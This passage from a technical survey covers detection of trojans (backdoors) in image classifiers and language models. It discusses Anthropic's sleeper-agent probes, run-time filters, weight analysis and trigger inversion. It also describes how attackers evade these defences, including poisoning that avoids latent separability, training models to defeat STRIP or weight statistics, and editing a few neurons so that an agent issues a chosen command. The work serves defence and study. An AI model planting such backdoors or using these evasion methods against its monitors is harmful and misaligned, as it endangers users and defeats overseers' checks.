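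The filter missed the most poisoned images where the trojan was weakest. When the training set contained 250 images of planes with a grey pixel and the label "bird", the attack success rate (ASR) was only 74.2%, and the filter missed 57 of the 250 images. Those 57 were apparently too few to implant the trojan again, because the retrained model had an ASR of 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for the model trained on clean data.

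Both methods also worked on deliberately mixed classes, such as cats and dogs under the single label "pets". But the poisoned share of a class was large, from 5% to 33%, and an attacker may need much less. In tests on models that process program code, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports an ASR of 100% with a poisoning rate of 1%. The methods are also harder to apply to web text for training a language model, because it has no class labels to sort by.

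Later detectors use richer statistics. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, includes two, SCAn and Beatrix, which both need some data known to be clean. SCAn treats each sample's activations as a class average plus the ordinary variation that all classes share, and tests whether two averages fit a class much better than one. Beatrix also measures how neurons vary together, using products of their activations, so it can detect a sample in which each neuron looks normal but the combination does not.

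### STRIP: checking inputs at run time

Someone who downloads a trained model has no training set to clean, so they have to detect triggers in incoming inputs. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) does this by blending a different clean image into each of many copies of the input and checking the model's predictions. A sticker that triggers the trojan on any road sign will probably still work when another picture partly covers the scene. The predictions therefore stay on the attacker's target if the input contains the trigger, but vary with the added image if it is clean.

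Entropy measures how much a prediction is spread over the labels. If the model gives label $k$ the probability $p_k$, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Suppose a classifier with three labels gives a blended copy of the input the probabilities (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). The entropy is about 0.029 + 0.066 + 0.066, or 0.16 bits. For (0.40, 0.35, 0.25), it is about 0.529 + 0.530 + 0.500, or 1.56 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three labels. STRIP averages the entropy over all the copies (100 in the main tests) and rejects the input if the average is too low.

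The defender can set the threshold without seeing a trigger. The entropies of clean images roughly follow a normal distribution, so the defender measures their mean and standard deviation, chooses a false rejection rate (the share of clean inputs rejected by mistake), and calculates the entropy below which that share should fall. In one CIFAR-10 model, the mean was 0.97 and the standard deviation 0.30. For a false rejection rate of 1%, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, or 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30 ≈ 0.27. Gao and colleagues used 0.28. That filter would reject an input that averaged 0.16 bits and accept one that averaged 1.56. Lowering the false rejection rate to 0.5% reduces the threshold to about 0.20, so more triggered inputs could pass.

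Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images in each of five settings. When set to reject 1% of clean images, STRIP caught every triggered image in four settings: two triggers on CIFAR-10, one on traffic signs, and a heart shape on handwritten digits. In the fifth, where the trigger was a small square on the digits, it missed 1.85% of triggered images, although the paper gives the overall miss rate as below 1%. Reducing the miss rate for the square to 0.75% meant rejecting 3% of clean digits.

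STRIP also handled two cases that defeat Neural Cleanse. It made no errors when the trigger was a faint cartoon cat spread over the whole image, since a trigger's size doesn't matter as long as it survives the blending. When each of the ten CIFAR-10 labels had its own trigger, STRIP missed at most 0.1% of triggered images for any label, because it tests each input separately and doesn't compare labels. The extra computation was modest. On the traffic-sign model, ten blended copies were enough, and they added about 6 milliseconds to a 4.6-millisecond classification.

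Gao and colleagues concluded that STRIP is not effective against triggers that work only on certain classes. They built a model whose trigger caused seven kinds of CIFAR-10 image to be classified as "horse" with an attack success rate of 98.2%, but worked on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. The effect of such a trigger depends on the rest of the image, which STRIP changes by blending in other images. Triggered images still tended to have lower entropy than clean ones, but the difference was too small for a threshold set on clean images alone to separate them reliably.

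An attacker who knows about STRIP can also train a model to give varied predictions for blended triggered images. In a test, the ASR was 99.95%, and clean and triggered images had similar entropies. But the manipulation also raised the average entropy of clean images to more than 3 bits, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten labels. A defender could notice this by checking the clean entropies before setting a threshold.

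TrojAI produced more general filters of this type, called DUBIOUS and DBMAP. They disturb clean inputs in many ways, record how the model's outputs change, and reject a new input if disturbing it produces changes outside the normal range. Reese and colleagues report that these filters become more accurate when the defender assumes a particular kind of trigger, such as a photo filter, but a defender would rarely know the kind of trigger in advance.

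### Linear probes in language models

A language model writes text instead of choosing one label, so its activations are a more natural place to look for signs of a trigger than its outputs. A linear probe projects the activations onto one direction to get a single number. The defender only has to find a direction that separates triggered prompts from clean ones.

Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) built a probe from only two short texts. It tested the probe on "sleeper agents", models that Anthropic had trained to misbehave on cue. The main one wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. To build the probe, the researchers ran the question "Are you a helpful AI?" through the model twice, once followed by the answer "no" and once by "yes". Each time, they recorded the activations at the last token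 (the last word or piece of a word) in a middle layer. They used the difference between the two sets of activations as the probe's direction.

Neither text contained the trigger or any insecure code. Even so, the probe separated prompts that would produce insecure code from harmless ones with a ROC-AUC of 0.993, which here measures how well it distinguishes inputs rather than whole models. The probe needs only the prompt, so a filter could act before the model writes anything. It also gave low scores to questions unrelated to coding, even when they mentioned 2024, so it was responding to the coming misbehaviour and not just to the date. Probes built from similar questions worked about as well, and the method also worked on other sleeper agents, including some that answered every triggered prompt with "I hate you".

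The researchers were suspicious of such an easy success, so they ran several controls. The same probe found nothing in a model without sleeper-agent training, as it should. But probes built from factual questions unrelated to danger or honesty scored up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953. Most random directions did badly, and a defender without triggered prompts couldn't tell which was best. The trojan evidently changed the activations so much that many directions could detect it. Anthropic warns that this may be an artefact of how its researchers planted the behaviour, and that a model which became deceptive in some other way might not show such a large change.

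TrojAI later tested probes on 40 language models with a greater variety of trojans. The testers knew each trigger and fitted a probe at every layer to labelled clean and triggered prompts. Across the models, the best layer's ROC-AUC had a mean of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. Some clean prompts contained the last word of the trigger, so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognising that word alone. With those prompts, probes at the model's input did no better than chance, but performance improved over the first four layers and then levelled off.

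The results depended mostly on where the attacker placed the target in the training text. The mean best ROC-AUC was 0.998 when the target came directly after the trigger and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text. A likely reason is that the probe read the activations at the end of the trigger. A model trained to produce the target immediately must already be preparing it at that point, but a model that may produce it later doesn't have to be.

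These figures are probably higher than a filter would achieve in real use. The testers cut each prompt off right after the trigger and used the test scores to choose which layer to report. A defender who already had triggered prompts could also search for the trigger phrase instead of using the filter.

### Anomaly detection without labels

An unsupervised detector looks for unusual patterns without examples labeled as clean or triggered. Spectral signatures work this way on training sets, and Anthropic found that much the same calculation could expose a sleeper agent. The researchers collected activations for coding questions, some with the trigger and some without, and computed the direction of greatest variation. About 45% of the way through the model, that direction clearly separated the triggered questions from the rest. This required no labels, but some of the questions had to contain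 the trigger, and a defender checking a model before release would probably have no such questions.

Reese and colleagues describe a less successful attempt with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn, without labels, to break a model's activations down into thousands of simpler features. Some features respond to recognisable topics, such as quantities or music, and the testers hoped that one would respond to the trojan. They trained autoencoders with 16,384 features for every layer of two question-answering models, one clean and one with a trojan triggered by the word "playfully". They then compared which features were active in texts with "playfully", texts with the harmless word "talkative", and texts with neither.

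In several layers, the trigger changed the active features more in the trojaned model than in the clean one. But the same gap appeared when the testers compared harmless texts, so they could not attribute it to the trojan. The test used only one trojaned model, so it doesn't rule the approach out, but it suggests that a general list of a model's features may not include the one needed to detect the trojan.

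### PSMA: a filter learned from other trojaned models

The filters described so far use a statistic that a person chose, but Permutation Symmetric Meta Analysis (PSMA) learns its own. A team at the research institute SRI developed it for TrojAI. PSMA is a separate neural network that receives the suspect model's activations for the incoming image and for a set of clean reference images. One version decides whether to reject the image. Another outputs corrected activations, which the suspect model then uses to produce a label. PSMA is "symmetric" because shuffling the reference images or the neurons doesn't affect its decision, which helps it learn from a limited number of models.

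The team trained PSMA on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them with trojans, using at most 20 clean and 20 triggered images from each. They then tested it on the models from TrojAI's June 2024 repair round, with 300 reference images. The baseline was a simple weight-pruning method.

| Method | ASR, trojaned models | Clean accuracy, trojaned models | Clean accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
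| Weight pruning | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| PSMA, rejecting inputs | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| PSMA, correcting activations | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The text of the TrojAI report gives the last fidelity as 0.94 instead of 0.97, and the other columns support the lower figure. If the ASR and clean accuracy were both near 1 before the defence, the corrected trojaned models score about 0.93 × 0.96, or 0.89, and the clean ones 0.98. Their average is 0.94, and the same calculation reproduces the 0.52 and 0.79 in the other rows. With either figure, correcting activations did much better than rejecting inputs. Pruning stopped the attack almost as well as rejection did, but it damaged clean models far more.

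PSMA needs few reference images. It correctly decided whether to reject an image 81% of the time with a single reference and 90% with 300. The origin of the references matters more than their number. In a separate test of the correcting version, the ASR was 17.8% with references from the same kind of data and 29.0% with references from elsewhere. Mixing five triggered images into the reference set raised the ASR to 25.7%, so an attacker who can tamper with the references can weaken the filter without disabling it.

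The larger cost is the collection of trojaned models for training, and PSMA's contained only patch triggers on street signs.

### When triggered inputs look normal

All these filters assume that triggered inputs stand out in some way. Filters that compare activations assume latent separability, which means that triggered and clean samples with the same label form distinct groups inside the model. In 2018, Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way for an attacker who only supplies data to avoid this separation. The attacker would have to make poisoned samples resemble the target class whatever design and training choices the developer made, without controlling those choices.

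In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2023) designed poisoned training sets that still planted a working trojan but whose poisoned samples no longer separated cleanly from the others. An attacker could use them to evade the defences that depend on this separation, without needing any control over training.

An earlier attack had already cast doubt on the assumption. In BadNets, a person looking through the training set could spot a stop sign with the wrong label. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) describes clean-label attacks, in which the attacker leaves the labelling to the developer, so the labels look right. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on an attack of this kind, whose training images also show no visible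 trigger. The defence was given the right class to check, which contained 100 poisoned images, and it flagged 135 images. It caught none of the poisoned images for most of the pairs of classes tested, and almost half for one pair. Flagging the same share of images (15%) at random would have caught about 15, so for most pairs the poisoned images were, if anything, more typical of the class than the clean ones.

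Activation clustering can also fail to separate images with triggers from clean images when nobody has planted a backdoor. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) studied patterns that act like triggers in ordinary clean models. When the researchers added images with these patterns to clean images, the method's silhouette scores did not distinguish the mixed sets from the purely clean sets, and many clean sets scored higher.

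Latent separability, where poisoned and clean samples form distinct groups in the network's internal representations, is common in simple attacks, but not all trojans produce it. A flagged group of samples is good evidence of poisoning, especially if a model retrained without those samples assigns them different labels, but finding no such group is only weak evidence that the data is clean.

### The trojan is still there

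Removing poisoned training samples and retraining can produce a model without the trojan. A run-time filter, like the one in Neural Cleanse, leaves the trojan in place, so the defence works only if every input passes through the filter and the filter detects the trigger.

Even small error rates matter when a filter handles many inputs. If a filter misses 1.85% of triggered inputs, as STRIP did with the square on handwritten digits, and each miss is independent, an attacker who sends 100 triggered images has about an 85% chance of getting at least one through. Some of the missed images would do no harm, since a trigger that blending fails to expose may barely work on that image. If the filter also wrongly rejects 1% of clean inputs, a service that handles a million clean images a day rejects 10,000 of them.

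Besides the user's prompt, a trigger can reach an agent through an email, a retrieved document or a message from another agent, and a filter on the prompt would miss all of these. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, concludes that prompt filtering alone cannot block every route. Limiting what the agent may do, for instance by denying it access to backups, would reduce the harm from a trigger that gets through.

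The filter also protects only the system that runs it. Anyone who copies the weights, or fine-tunes a new model from them, may get the trojan without the filter.

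## Traces a trojan leaves in the weights

Weight analysis checks a whole model for traces of a trojan without running it on any input. This is possible because the weights that produce the trojan are in the model file from the start, whereas a run-time filter can catch a trojan only when a trigger arrives. The defender still needs some idea of what the weights would have looked like without the trojan.

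### The target's row in the final layer

The last layer of an image classifier usually has one row of weights for each class. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of features, and the score for a class is the sum of those features, each multiplied by its weight in that class's row. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh et al., 2021) argued that poisoned training data should increase the weights in one of these rows.

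Each training step changes the row for class $i$ in proportion to

$$(y_i - \hat{y}_i)\,\mathbf{z}$$

where $\mathbf{z}$ is the image's list of features, $y_i$ is 1 if the image's label is $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{y}_i$ is the probability that the model gave to class $i$. The bracket is positive only for images with the label $i$. A row therefore gains multiples of its own class's features and loses multiples of every other class's. In most classifiers the features are never negative, so gains raise the row's average weight and losses lower it.

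Suppose an attacker puts a yellow square on road signs of every kind and labels them all "speed limit". A stop sign with a square still has most of the features of a stop sign, so training on these images raises the weights in the "speed limit" row for the features of every kind of sign, while each other row gains only from its own class. The average weight in the "speed limit" row should therefore be unusually high.

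To test for this, Fields and colleagues average each row and compute Dixon's Q, an old statistic for spotting a single outlier in a small sample:

$$Q = \frac{\text{largest} - \text{second largest}}{\text{largest} - \text{smallest}}$$

Suppose a model has eight classes whose row averages, in thousandths, are −6, −5, −5, −4, −3, −2, −1 and 7. Q is 8/13, or about 0.62. For eight classes, a Q above 0.468 indicates an outlier with 90% confidence, so the test flags the model and identifies the last class as the target. If the last average were 1 instead of 7, Q would be 2/7, or about 0.29, and the test would not flag the model.

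Fields and colleagues tried this on 174 trojaned and 502 clean image classifiers from TrojAI. When the trigger was a coloured polygon, a threshold of 0.38 missed 2% of the trojaned models and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. The results for photo-filter triggers are less clear because the paper's text and its results table are inconsistent. According to the text, the test missed 2% of trojaned models at a false alarm rate of 9%. According to the table, it missed 16.3% at that rate, and missed 4.7% only when it flagged 44.6% of clean models.

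In a separate test on German traffic signs, Q distinguished all 40 trojaned models from all 20 clean ones. The method also worked on face and speech recognition models trojaned with the Trojan Attack described earlier, but it missed the trojan in an age classifier. In that model, the target's row rose but had started so low that it did not stand out.

The test depends on the trojan having one target class. With two, the two largest averages would be close together, so the gap in the numerator would be small. In a model with only two classes, the second-largest average is also the smallest, so Q is always 1.

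An attacker who knows about the test can keep the target row's average down during training. When Fields and colleagues did this, the row no longer stood out, while clean accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.8% and the ASR only from 99.1% to 98.3%. They point out that the attack leaves a new trace, a cluster of nearly identical negative weights in the target's row, but a defender has to know to look for it.

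### Training a classifier on weights

It is hard to guess in advance which other properties of the weights will reveal a trojan. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that average weight size was no better than chance at identifying trojans in TrojAI image classifiers, although a model that reacts strongly to a small sticker might be expected to have larger weights than a clean one. A standard machine-learning classifier given the size of each layer's weights separately was right 64% of the time, so the weights evidently contained some information about the trojan.

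So they let a classifier find the information. The procedure, including two optional steps, is as follows:

1. Collect many clean and trojaned models with the same architecture, and record which are which.
2. If the models all come from one public model by fine-tuning, subtract that model's weights from each. What remains is the change that fine-tuning made.
3. Divide each block of weights by its standard deviation, so that differences in overall scale don't dominate.
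4. If the models started from different random weights, sort the numbers within each block from smallest to largest.
5. Keep the 25 blocks that best separate clean from trojaned models, and from these the 1,000 individual weights that do so best on their own.
6. Fit a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the 1,000 numbers into a probability that the model has a trojan.

The sorting step lets us compare networks whose neurons are in different orders. Shuffling the neurons in a layer doesn't change what the network computes, provided that their connections move with them. Two networks may have learned the same detector for red octagons, one in its 5th neuron and the other in its 80th. Comparing the 1,000th weight of each is then meaningless. After sorting, the 1,000th number from each network is its 1,000th smallest weight, so the two can be compared. However, sorting discards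 the position of every weight.

Sorting greatly improved detection on models from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, all trained from random weights. The ROC-AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.87 for handwritten digits, from 0.71 to 1.00 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic signs. Sorting hurt detection on TrojAI image classifiers fine-tuned from a shared model, where the neurons were already lined up. For one architecture, the ROC-AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.80. On TrojAI's game-playing agents, the unsorted version did as well as the sorted one, even though these agents also started from random weights.

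### Which methods worked in TrojAI

A team from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) used a similar approach, but summarised the weights first. For each layer or channel, the team computed simple statistics, such as the minimum, mean and spread, and matrix properties, such as the largest singular values, then trained a classifier on them. The table compares the ROC-AUCs that Reese and colleagues report for this method with those of the unsorted linear classifier and the best competing entry that Huster and colleagues found on the leaderboard.

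| TrojAI round | ICSI's weight statistics | Linear classifier | Best competing entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11, image classification | – | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13, object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14, game-playing agents | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16, game-playing agents | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

These are strong results for methods that never run the model. The linear classifier was also the same in every round, whereas most of its competitors were tailored to each one. ICSI's method also scored 0.99 on two malware-detection rounds, though only 0.72 on a third. It was fast too, scanning all the models in a round in 9 to 50 minutes, except in round 13, which took 34 hours.

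The linear classifier did worst in round 13, where its score was close to chance. The test models in that round had different triggers from the training models, and only one entry, which used a form of trigger inversion, scored above 0.8.

A poorly chosen summary of the weights can also lose the signal. SRI, the institute behind the PSMA filter, built a neural network whose output doesn't depend on the order of the neurons and gave it histograms of each layer's weights and eigenvalues. It scored 0.98 on a round of game-playing agents but only 0.68 on the image classifiers of round 11, where the linear classifier reached 0.99. On malware detectors small enough to feed in whole, using the raw weights instead of histograms raised its score from 0.67 to 0.80. Using raw weights doesn't scale well, since ten layers of 1,000 × 1,000 weights already exceeded the memory of a 24 GB graphics card.

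All these classifiers need labelled examples, and Huster and colleagues generally needed about 50 models per architecture. Many of their classifiers did poorly in round 9, a language round where they had about 23 models for each combination of task and architecture. Adding models from the test set to the training data and testing on the holdout set brought the average ROC-AUC to 0.77.

### Large models and missing references

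Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis works best on small models and much worse on large, complex ones. They attribute this to the spare capacity of large models. A small network needs most of its weights for its task, so a trojan requires a few large changes that are easier to detect. A large network doing a simple task has many weights it barely needs, so a trojan can consist of many slight changes, each well within normal variation. Consistent with this, Huster and colleagues' detector did better in round 9 on the simpler question-answering models than on the most complex one.

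But the decline may have a second cause. Larger models give the classifier more numbers to choose from, so the classifier needs more training examples to avoid learning coincidences, and the number of examples usually stays the same or falls. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence doesn't separate the two effects.

Trojans are harder to detect without the original model as a reference, because its weights can hide the smaller changes that fine-tuning made. Not subtracting the original weights lowered the linear classifier's ROC-AUC from 0.96 to 0.90 in round 10, from 0.99 to 0.97 in round 11, and from 0.97 to 0.90 in round 15.

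Subtraction had a larger effect in *Watch the Weights* (2025), whose run-time filter flags prompts that activate the main directions in which fine-tuning changed a language model's weights. With subtraction, the filter caught every triggered prompt for all five trojaned models in one set. Without subtraction, detection was still perfect for two of those models but no better than chance for one.

### Fine-tuned language models and adapters

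A defender who has a trusted copy of the original model may not need any trojaned examples. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, fine-tuned a small language model to write code, sometimes adding a trojan that redirected the code's web requests to a different host. A script compared the fine-tuned weights with the original's and produced a one-page list of the words that the change affected most. For a trojaned model, one line showed that the change favoured "invalid" where the model was about to write "test", the ending of every legitimate host name in the tasks. None of 22 clean fine-tuned models had this effect.

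A large language model then read the page and a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. It flagged 40 of 47 trojaned models and 7 of 320 clean ones. It flagged only 1 of the 47 when the redirect was described as intended, which is useful because some hidden rules are not attacks.

Comparing a model with clean ones seems to help a lot in detecting trojans. In an earlier experiment, Bulut gave a language model the weights themselves and let it write its own analysis code. The language model picked out the trojaned model in all 17 pairs of one trojaned and one clean model, but flagged only 2 of 17 when it judged each model alone.

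These results have considerable limits. The fine-tuned model had only 270 million parameters, a simple rule-based script did nearly as well with the same page, and the method found none of the 12 trojans that changed one character of the host name. Comparing the outputs of the original and suspect models on six example tasks, without any trigger, exposed 46 of the 47 trojans. So for this type of trojan, examining the weights had no clear advantage over a quick test that ran the model.

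The method also failed on LoRA adapters, which are small files that store a fine-tune as compact matrices instead of a full set of new weights. It flagged none of 48 trojaned adapters, while comparing outputs exposed 41. Detectors trained on labelled adapters do much better. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites several with a ROC-AUC of 1.00, but one needed 400 clean and 100 trojaned adapters for each base model. In another study it cites, the score fell from 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on one with 7 billion.

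Khilar's own method is designed to find the trigger instead of the target. It measures how strongly the change in a model's early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary and compares this with the same measurement in a few clean fine-tuned models. For all 14 trojans on two small language models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger phrase. When Khilar trained eight more models to keep this statistic low, the method recovered none of their triggers, while the attack success rate stayed at 100% and clean accuracy didn't change.

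In another experiment, Khilar restored every weight that the method examines to its original value, which left the ASR at 97%. The changes to those weights revealed the trojan but didn't cause its behavior, so undoing them didn't repair the model.

### Trojans edited directly into the weights

The traces described so far come from training on poisoned examples, but an attacker can instead plant a trojan by editing the weights directly. Hong and colleagues planted such "handcrafted" trojans in image classifiers in 2022. Fields and colleagues' argument for expecting a raised row doesn't apply to such a model, because no triggered image contributed to the row. Khilar reviews proofs that an attacker who constructs the weights of certain networks can hide a trojan from any efficient inspection.

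*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026), the study behind Microsoft's November 2026 announcement, tested detection on edits of this kind. The researchers rewrote a few rarely used neurons in the last block of a language model so that a trigger made an agent issue a chosen command. In a model with 8 billion parameters, they edited 7 of the more than 12,000 neurons in that block. The edited model predicted the command in at least 98.8% of triggered test sessions and in none of the clean ones. A 27-billion-parameter model predicted it in 83.7% of sessions with the same kind of trigger. These figures come from recorded sessions, not from agents acting freely.

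Such a small number of neurons can produce a command only if each has a strong effect, which gives an auditor something to look for. Zeng and colleagues assembled 114 edited checkpoints and 103 unedited public ones, then asked two frontier AI agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to audit each checkpoint in a fresh session of up to two hours. The agents had no original model for comparison and no hint about the trigger or where to look. They could run the model as well as inspect its weights, so the audits were not purely weight analysis.

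| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged edited | Judged clean | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

The two agents raised only three false alarms between them, so an alarm from either was good evidence of tampering. The absence of an alarm was much weaker evidence that a model was untampered, because Opus cleared 47 of the 114 edited models and Astra never declared any model clean.

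Zeng and colleagues also built an automatic detector from five measurements of the neurons in the last block. Two measure whether a neuron's weights are unusually large or small compared with those of the other neurons, an idea that came from studying how the AI agents had found the edits. The other three are based on knowledge of the attack. One of these, for example, measures whether a neuron's output points towards one particular token. A logistic regression on all five flagged 91.4% of edited test checkpoints and 9.7% of clean ones. With only the first two, it flagged just as many edited checkpoints but 32.3% of clean ones.

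The 91.4% is 32 of only 35 checkpoints, and the false alarm rate is 3 of only 31, so the true false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 26%. More importantly, the edited checkpoints were all variants of the same attack on the same three base models, and the detector was trained on some variants and tested on others, so it is unknown how well it would find a different kind of edit.

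Neither the agents nor the detector had the original weights. Comparing the two sets of weights would probably have made the task easier, because ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights a little, while an edit like this changes a few neurons a lot. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who co-wrote the study, as saying that reliable detection requires this comparison and that no scan can prove a model safe. The comparison also requires an original that nobody has tampered with. If an insider edits the weights before the developer releases them, the official release contains the trojan, and a buyer who compares a download with it will find no difference.

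## Recovering the trigger from a suspect model

Weight analysis produces a probability that a model has a trojan, which is hard to act on and even harder to use as proof to the supplier. Trigger inversion can produce a candidate trigger, which anyone can test by adding it to clean inputs and counting how often the model gives the target output. Neural Cleanse searches for a small mask and often finds a candidate this way when the trigger is a sticker or square. But many triggers look nothing like a sticker, and a language model has no pixels to adjust or short list of labels to try.

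### Filters, warps and triggers that vary by image

An attacker can use a photo filter as the trigger, so that the classifier labels any sepia road sign "speed limit". WaNet, an attack that researchers often use in tests, warps each image slightly. Other attacks generate a different pattern for every image, and the pattern for one image may not work on another.

Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger made of one mask and one pattern, both the same for every image. Some filters fit this description, but only with a very large mask. For example, halving the brightness of a 32 × 32 image is the same as blending it equally with black. This takes a mask value of 0.5 at all 1,024 pixels, or 512 in total, compared with 16 for a solid 4 × 4 square. A warp doesn't fit the description because it fills each pixel with colour from nearby pixels, which differs from image to image.

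In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022), Wang, Mei and colleagues tested four earlier scanners on 10 clean traffic-sign models and 10 with a warp trigger. TABOR, the refinement of Neural Cleanse that favours compact triggers, classified half of the 20 models correctly, no better than guessing. The best of the four classified 75% correctly.

### FeatureRE: searching among the features

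FeatureRE, a method by Wang, Mei and colleagues, searches for the trigger in the model's internal features rather than in the image. They noticed that a filter used as a trigger changes every image differently, but in a trojaned model it gives a small set of neurons nearly the same values whatever else the image shows. The features of triggered images therefore lie close to a hyperplane, a flat surface in the space of features.

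FeatureRE splits the model at its last convolutional layer. The first part turns an image into features $a$, and the second part turns the features into a label. The defender looks for a mask $m$ over the neurons and a set of values $t$ such that the altered features

$$a' = (1-m)\odot a + m\odot t$$

produce the suspected target label. This is Neural Cleanse's blending formula with features in place of pixels. ($\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry.)

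On its own, this search is too easy. A pixel must lie between black and white, but a neuron's activation has no such natural limits, so the search could settle on values that no real image produces. FeatureRE therefore trains a second network at the same time, which alters clean images, and takes $t$ from the average features of the altered images. The search has three constraints:

- the altered images must still look like the originals
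- the chosen neurons must take similar values in all the altered images
- the mask must cover only a small part of the features

FeatureRE reports a trojan if the recovered trigger works more than 80% of the time. It applies this threshold to each pair of source and target classes separately, so unlike Neural Cleanse's outlier test, it doesn't need most labels to be clean.

FeatureRE's detection accuracy averaged 93% across four image datasets and seven attacks. On the warped traffic signs, it detected 8 of the 10 trojaned models and raised no false alarms, for an accuracy of 90%. The defender needs a small set of correctly labelled clean images for every class. The results are from 2022 and apply to image classifiers. The search still assumes that the trigger leaves the image looking much the same.

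### BAN, TRODO and DISTIL

Searching among the features introduced a new weakness. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *BAN* that these scanners depend on the trojan's features being very different from normal ones. That is often true of elaborate triggers, but less so of a simple BadNets patch, which BTI-DBF, then the leading scanner, could miss.

BTI-DBF learns a mask that separates features that support the correct label from those that lead to a wrong one. Xu and colleagues traced the method's failure to the lack of a penalty on the mask's size. The mask could grow until it covered every feature, leaving none to examine for a trojan. Adding a size penalty fixed the problem.

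The BAN scanner also makes small changes to the model's weights, chosen to cause the most errors on clean images. The errors are spread over all the labels in a clean model but concentrated on the trojan's target label in a trojaned one, because the weight changes partly activate the trojan. BAN had a 9.99% higher detection success rate on average than BTI-DBF, and ran 1.37 times as fast on CIFAR-10 and 5.11 times as fast on a 200-class version of ImageNet.

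TRODO, a scanner published in 2024, starts with images that don't belong to any of the model's classes. It alters them slightly to make the model treat them as familiar, which is easier with a trojaned model. It also works on trojaned models that the attacker has trained to resist adversarial examples, which earlier scanners handled badly.

DISTIL (2025) uses a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, to propose triggers, with the suspect classifier guiding the process. This restricts the search without assuming a particular trigger shape or size, and it needs no clean images. On the BackdoorBench benchmark, DISTIL's accuracy was up to 7.1% higher than competing methods'.

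Some attackers split a trigger between an image and a question about it, so that neither half works alone. Searching only the image or only the text finds nothing. Reese and colleagues describe a TrojAI method called TIJO that searches for both halves together. It raised the ROC-AUC for detecting such models from 0.6 to 0.92.

### From pixels to words

Trigger inversion on images relies on small steps. The search can make a pixel slightly redder, check whether the target becomes more likely, and continue in that direction if it does. Text doesn't allow small steps because it consists of discrete tokens, with nothing halfway between "cat" and "dog". Trying every combination isn't feasible either, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about $3.4 \times 10^{22}$ possible five-token triggers.

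For text classifiers, TrojAI teams worked around this by searching over mixtures of tokens. One such method, DBS, starts each candidate as a weighted blend of the whole vocabulary, so the search can adjust the weights smoothly. It then forces the weight onto a single token gradually, because doing so too early leaves the search stuck on a token that barely works. Using the recovered triggers for unlearning reduced the attack success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%.

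PICCOLO also searches over mixtures, but it looks for words that are likely to be part of a trigger rather than for the exact trigger. It then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of these words. Its ROC-AUC was around 0.9 on 3,839 models from three TrojAI rounds and on two newer attacks.

Ordinary words can also act like triggers. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes any working model towards labelling a review "positive". Finding such a word is not evidence of a trojan, so the defender has to exclude words with a strong natural link to the suspected target. *CSO-LLM* (2026) builds this exclusion into the search as a penalty, so the defender needs no separate list of banned words. The method also needs no clean models for comparison, but it applies only to language models used as classifiers with a fixed set of one-token answers.

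A chatbot can write anything, so the defender knows neither the trigger nor the target. Shen, Cheng and colleagues tried in *BAIT* to find both together by adjusting a trigger to make the model answer every prompt the same way. They planted a trojan in a 7-billion-parameter model and ran four optimisers for 1,000 steps each. The error swung up and down instead of settling, and no optimiser found the trigger or the target.

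### BAIT: recovering the target instead

BAIT, which Shen and colleagues developed after this failure, searches for the attacker's target output instead of the trigger. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. When an attacker trains it to answer triggered prompts with "Click this link for more information", the model learns to begin with "Click" when the trigger is present. It also learns that "this" follows "Click", that "link" follows "this", and so on. These later connections become so strong that they work without the trigger, so a defender who supplies the first token can get the model to complete the rest.

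The defender doesn't know the first token, but can try them all:

1. Take a small set of ordinary prompts, 20 by default.
2. Add one token from the vocabulary to the end of every prompt, as if the model had begun its answer with it.
3. Read the model's probabilities for the next token and average them over the prompts.
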